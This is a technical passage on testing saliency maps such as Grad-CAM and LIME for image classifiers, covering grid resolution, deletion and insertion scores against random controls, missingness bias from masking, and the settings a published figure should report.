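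The highlight moves from cell to cell with the object, but the grid determines its exact position and outline. A caption can therefore describe the highlight's general area but not its edge. If the highlight doesn't move even after a full-cell shift, it probably comes from padding at the image border or a bug in the code.

Shifting the image by half a cell, or 16 pixels, is useful because a 32-pixel shift may change very little. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) shows that a layer that moves its filters several positions at a time reproduces a shift exactly only when the shift is a multiple of that step. A 32-pixel shift should therefore move ResNet-50's cell values by one cell without changing them, except near the border. A 16-pixel shift can change the values.

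The class score can also change. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) calls it an error to assume that an object's position doesn't affect convolutional networks. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60 after the shift, the two maps explain noticeably different outputs, so a difference between the maps may not come from the grid.

For LIME, the equivalent test is to change the segmentation. Suppose quickshift highlights a region of 1,490 pixels around the symbol, SLIC highlights one of 500, and the two share 300 pixels. The shared area is a good place to look for the evidence, but the overlap doesn't prove the evidence is there, because LIME gives each region a single weight. If SLIC instead highlights a region without the symbol, the claim about the symbol loses support.

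### Comparing a map with a random order

Deletion and insertion scores also need a control. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) compared Grad-CAM with a random order of pixels on a hand-sign classifier, and *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) did the same on a crop-disease classifier. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

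| Order of pixels | Hand signs, deletion | Hand signs, insertion | Crop diseases, deletion | Crop diseases, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | 0.225 | 0.902 |

Grad-CAM's insertion score is higher for crop diseases than for hand signs, but so is its baseline. A random order already scores 0.902 on the crop images, so Grad-CAM adds only 0.030, compared with 0.283 for hand signs. The 0.030 margin is also uncertain because Mandal and colleagues used 200 images for the maps but only 50 for the random order, and they give no confidence interval.

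In the deletion test, Grad-CAM clearly beat the random order for hand signs but did worse than random for crop diseases. Mandal and colleagues attribute the crop disease result to the leaf filling most of the frame, so that removing one compact area leaves enough diseased tissue elsewhere for the model to make the same prediction. They therefore rely more on insertion and on the drop in confidence when the map masks the image. They write that both measures favour the maps over the random order, but they report no random result for the confidence drop.

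Their explanation is plausible, but the random order may also do damage in another way, by scattering altered pixels over the whole leaf, which looks like noise. In a separate test, adding noise at five strengths lowered this classifier's accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, while blurring lowered it by only 9.

The random scores also suggest that the two tests used different replacements. Removing a random 30% of the pixels produces the same kind of image as restoring a random 70%, so with the same replacement, a random order should score about the same on both tests. Instead, it scored 0.225 on deletion and 0.902 on insertion for crop diseases, and 0.211 and 0.605 for hand signs. Both papers mention only a blurred baseline, but the deletion tests may have used something harsher, such as a constant colour.

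Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, show how much the shape of the hidden area can matter. They blacked out 16×16-pixel squares of ImageNet photographs and measured the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve, which was 0.340 when they removed the most important squares first and 0.181 when they removed squares at random. Random removal did more damage because scattered black squares resemble a maze or crossword. When they used a masking method designed to avoid such artifacts, removing the most important squares first did more damage, with an area of 0.484 compared with 0.577 for random removal.

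The same map, mirrored or moved to another part of the image, is a better control than random pixels. This keeps the area and shape of the hidden patches roughly the same and changes only their position. If the original map does no better than these controls, the test gives no evidence that it highlights the right place.

A control can also show that a map with an ordinary-looking score is poor. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested classifiers of semiconductor-wafer defects. For a ResNet, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.486, against 0.498 for random pixels. For a DenseNet, it was 0.544, against 0.508 for random pixels. Training the DenseNet with other random seeds gave Grad-CAM scores of 0.514 and 0.519, so changing the seed alone affected the score almost as much as replacing Grad-CAM's pixel order with a random one. The random pixels were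 scattered here too, so the comparison may understate Grad-CAM's accuracy.

### Images the classifier never met

Hiding part of an image creates a picture unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the class score may come from the unfamiliar picture rather than the missing evidence. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect missingness bias. When they blacked out random patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image hidden, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content.

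This bias affects LIME because LIME hides about half the regions in every copy of the image. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the top regions for every pair of colours. For the ResNet-50, the top regions agreed little more than random selections did. Hiding the top regions also changed this network's predictions about as fast as hiding random ones, whether LIME had ranked the regions for this network, another ResNet-50, or a vision transformer.

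Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the bias:

- ROAR, a 2018 test, retrains the network on images with pixels removed. Jain and colleagues found that training with half the patches missing made a ResNet much less sensitive to hidden patches. But Balasubramanian and Feizi object that the retrained network is no longer the one that needs explaining.
- ROAD fills the gaps without retraining. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses its noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise.
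- Inpainting, as in LILI, produces more natural images but can redraw the evidence.
- A vision transformer can leave out the tokens of the hidden patches, so it needs no replacement colour.
- Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking does something similar for convolutional networks. It masks the hidden area at every layer and fills a narrow band along its edge with averages of neighbouring values.

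The choice of how to hide patches can decide whether a map appears to beat chance. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested Grad-CAM on a vision transformer for breast MRI. The "black" and "white" they used to hide patches were far outside the scans' normal brightness range. Attention masking instead stops the network from using the hidden patches at all.

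| Replacement | Grad-CAM, deletion | Random order, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.347 | 0.355 |
| White | 0.332 | 0.409 |
| Lowest brightness in the scan | 0.323 | 0.476 |
| Attention masking | 0.336 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM's score barely changed with the replacement, but the random order's score varied widely. With black patches, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so Grad-CAM looks no better than chance, while with attention masking it is clearly better. This is probably because black patches disrupted the network wherever they were placed. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so these scores may not carry over to a stronger one, but they are a good reason to try a second replacement.

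The objection is weaker when the test hides a single small mark. The parcel's symbol covers 64 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.13% of the image, and the control patches introduce similar artifacts. Showing the symbol alone is much riskier because it replaces almost the whole image. A high score is still informative if control patches of the same size, also shown alone, score low, but a low score may only mean that the classifier can't handle such an unusual image.

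Even with control patches, a patch shaped like the mark can reveal what it hides, as a black patch in the shape of sunglasses does. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits ROAD with showing that the shape of the hidden area can leak information about the class. To measure this leakage, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut the mask into four pieces and moved each to the opposite corner of the image. For a small mark, it is simpler to hide a rectangle around it and use the same rectangle for the controls.

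The replacement colour can also suggest a different class. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests, the network often mistook a blacked-out prairie grouse for a black grouse. Checking which class gains probability when the original one loses it can help detect this effect.

### What a published figure should state

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) explains that a deletion or insertion test measures different things depending on what replaces the pixels, how the replacement is applied and how large each step is. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same map and classifier. The settings used to generate the map matter just as much.

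The table lists what a figure should give, with invented values for the parcel.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier and class score | ResNet-50, "fragile", raw score 7.2, probability 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM layer and grid | Last convolutional layer, 7×7 cells, each 32×32 pixels |
| Upsampling and scaling | Bilinear, align_corners=False, maximum of 0.8 before scaling |
| LIME segmentation | Quickshift, kernel_size 4, max_dist 200, ratio 0.2, 58 regions |
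| LIME replacement and samples | Mean colour of each region, 1,000 copies per run |
| Variation between runs | Ten runs with the same regions, top weight 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02 |
| Test of the mark | 64 pixels, flat colour and blur, 25 control patches |
| Result | 0.90 to 0.31 with flat colour, lowest control 0.83 |

A paper should measure the variation between LIME runs on the image shown in its figure, because stability differs between images. In Lindl and colleagues' test, the agreement between LIME runs (where 1 is perfect) had a standard deviation of 0.080 across images. If a paper makes a claim about a type of classifier, it should also report the variation between networks trained with different seeds.

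Most of these details can go in a supplement if the caption has no room, but the grid size and the number of regions should stay next to the picture because readers need them to judge how precisely the map can locate anything.
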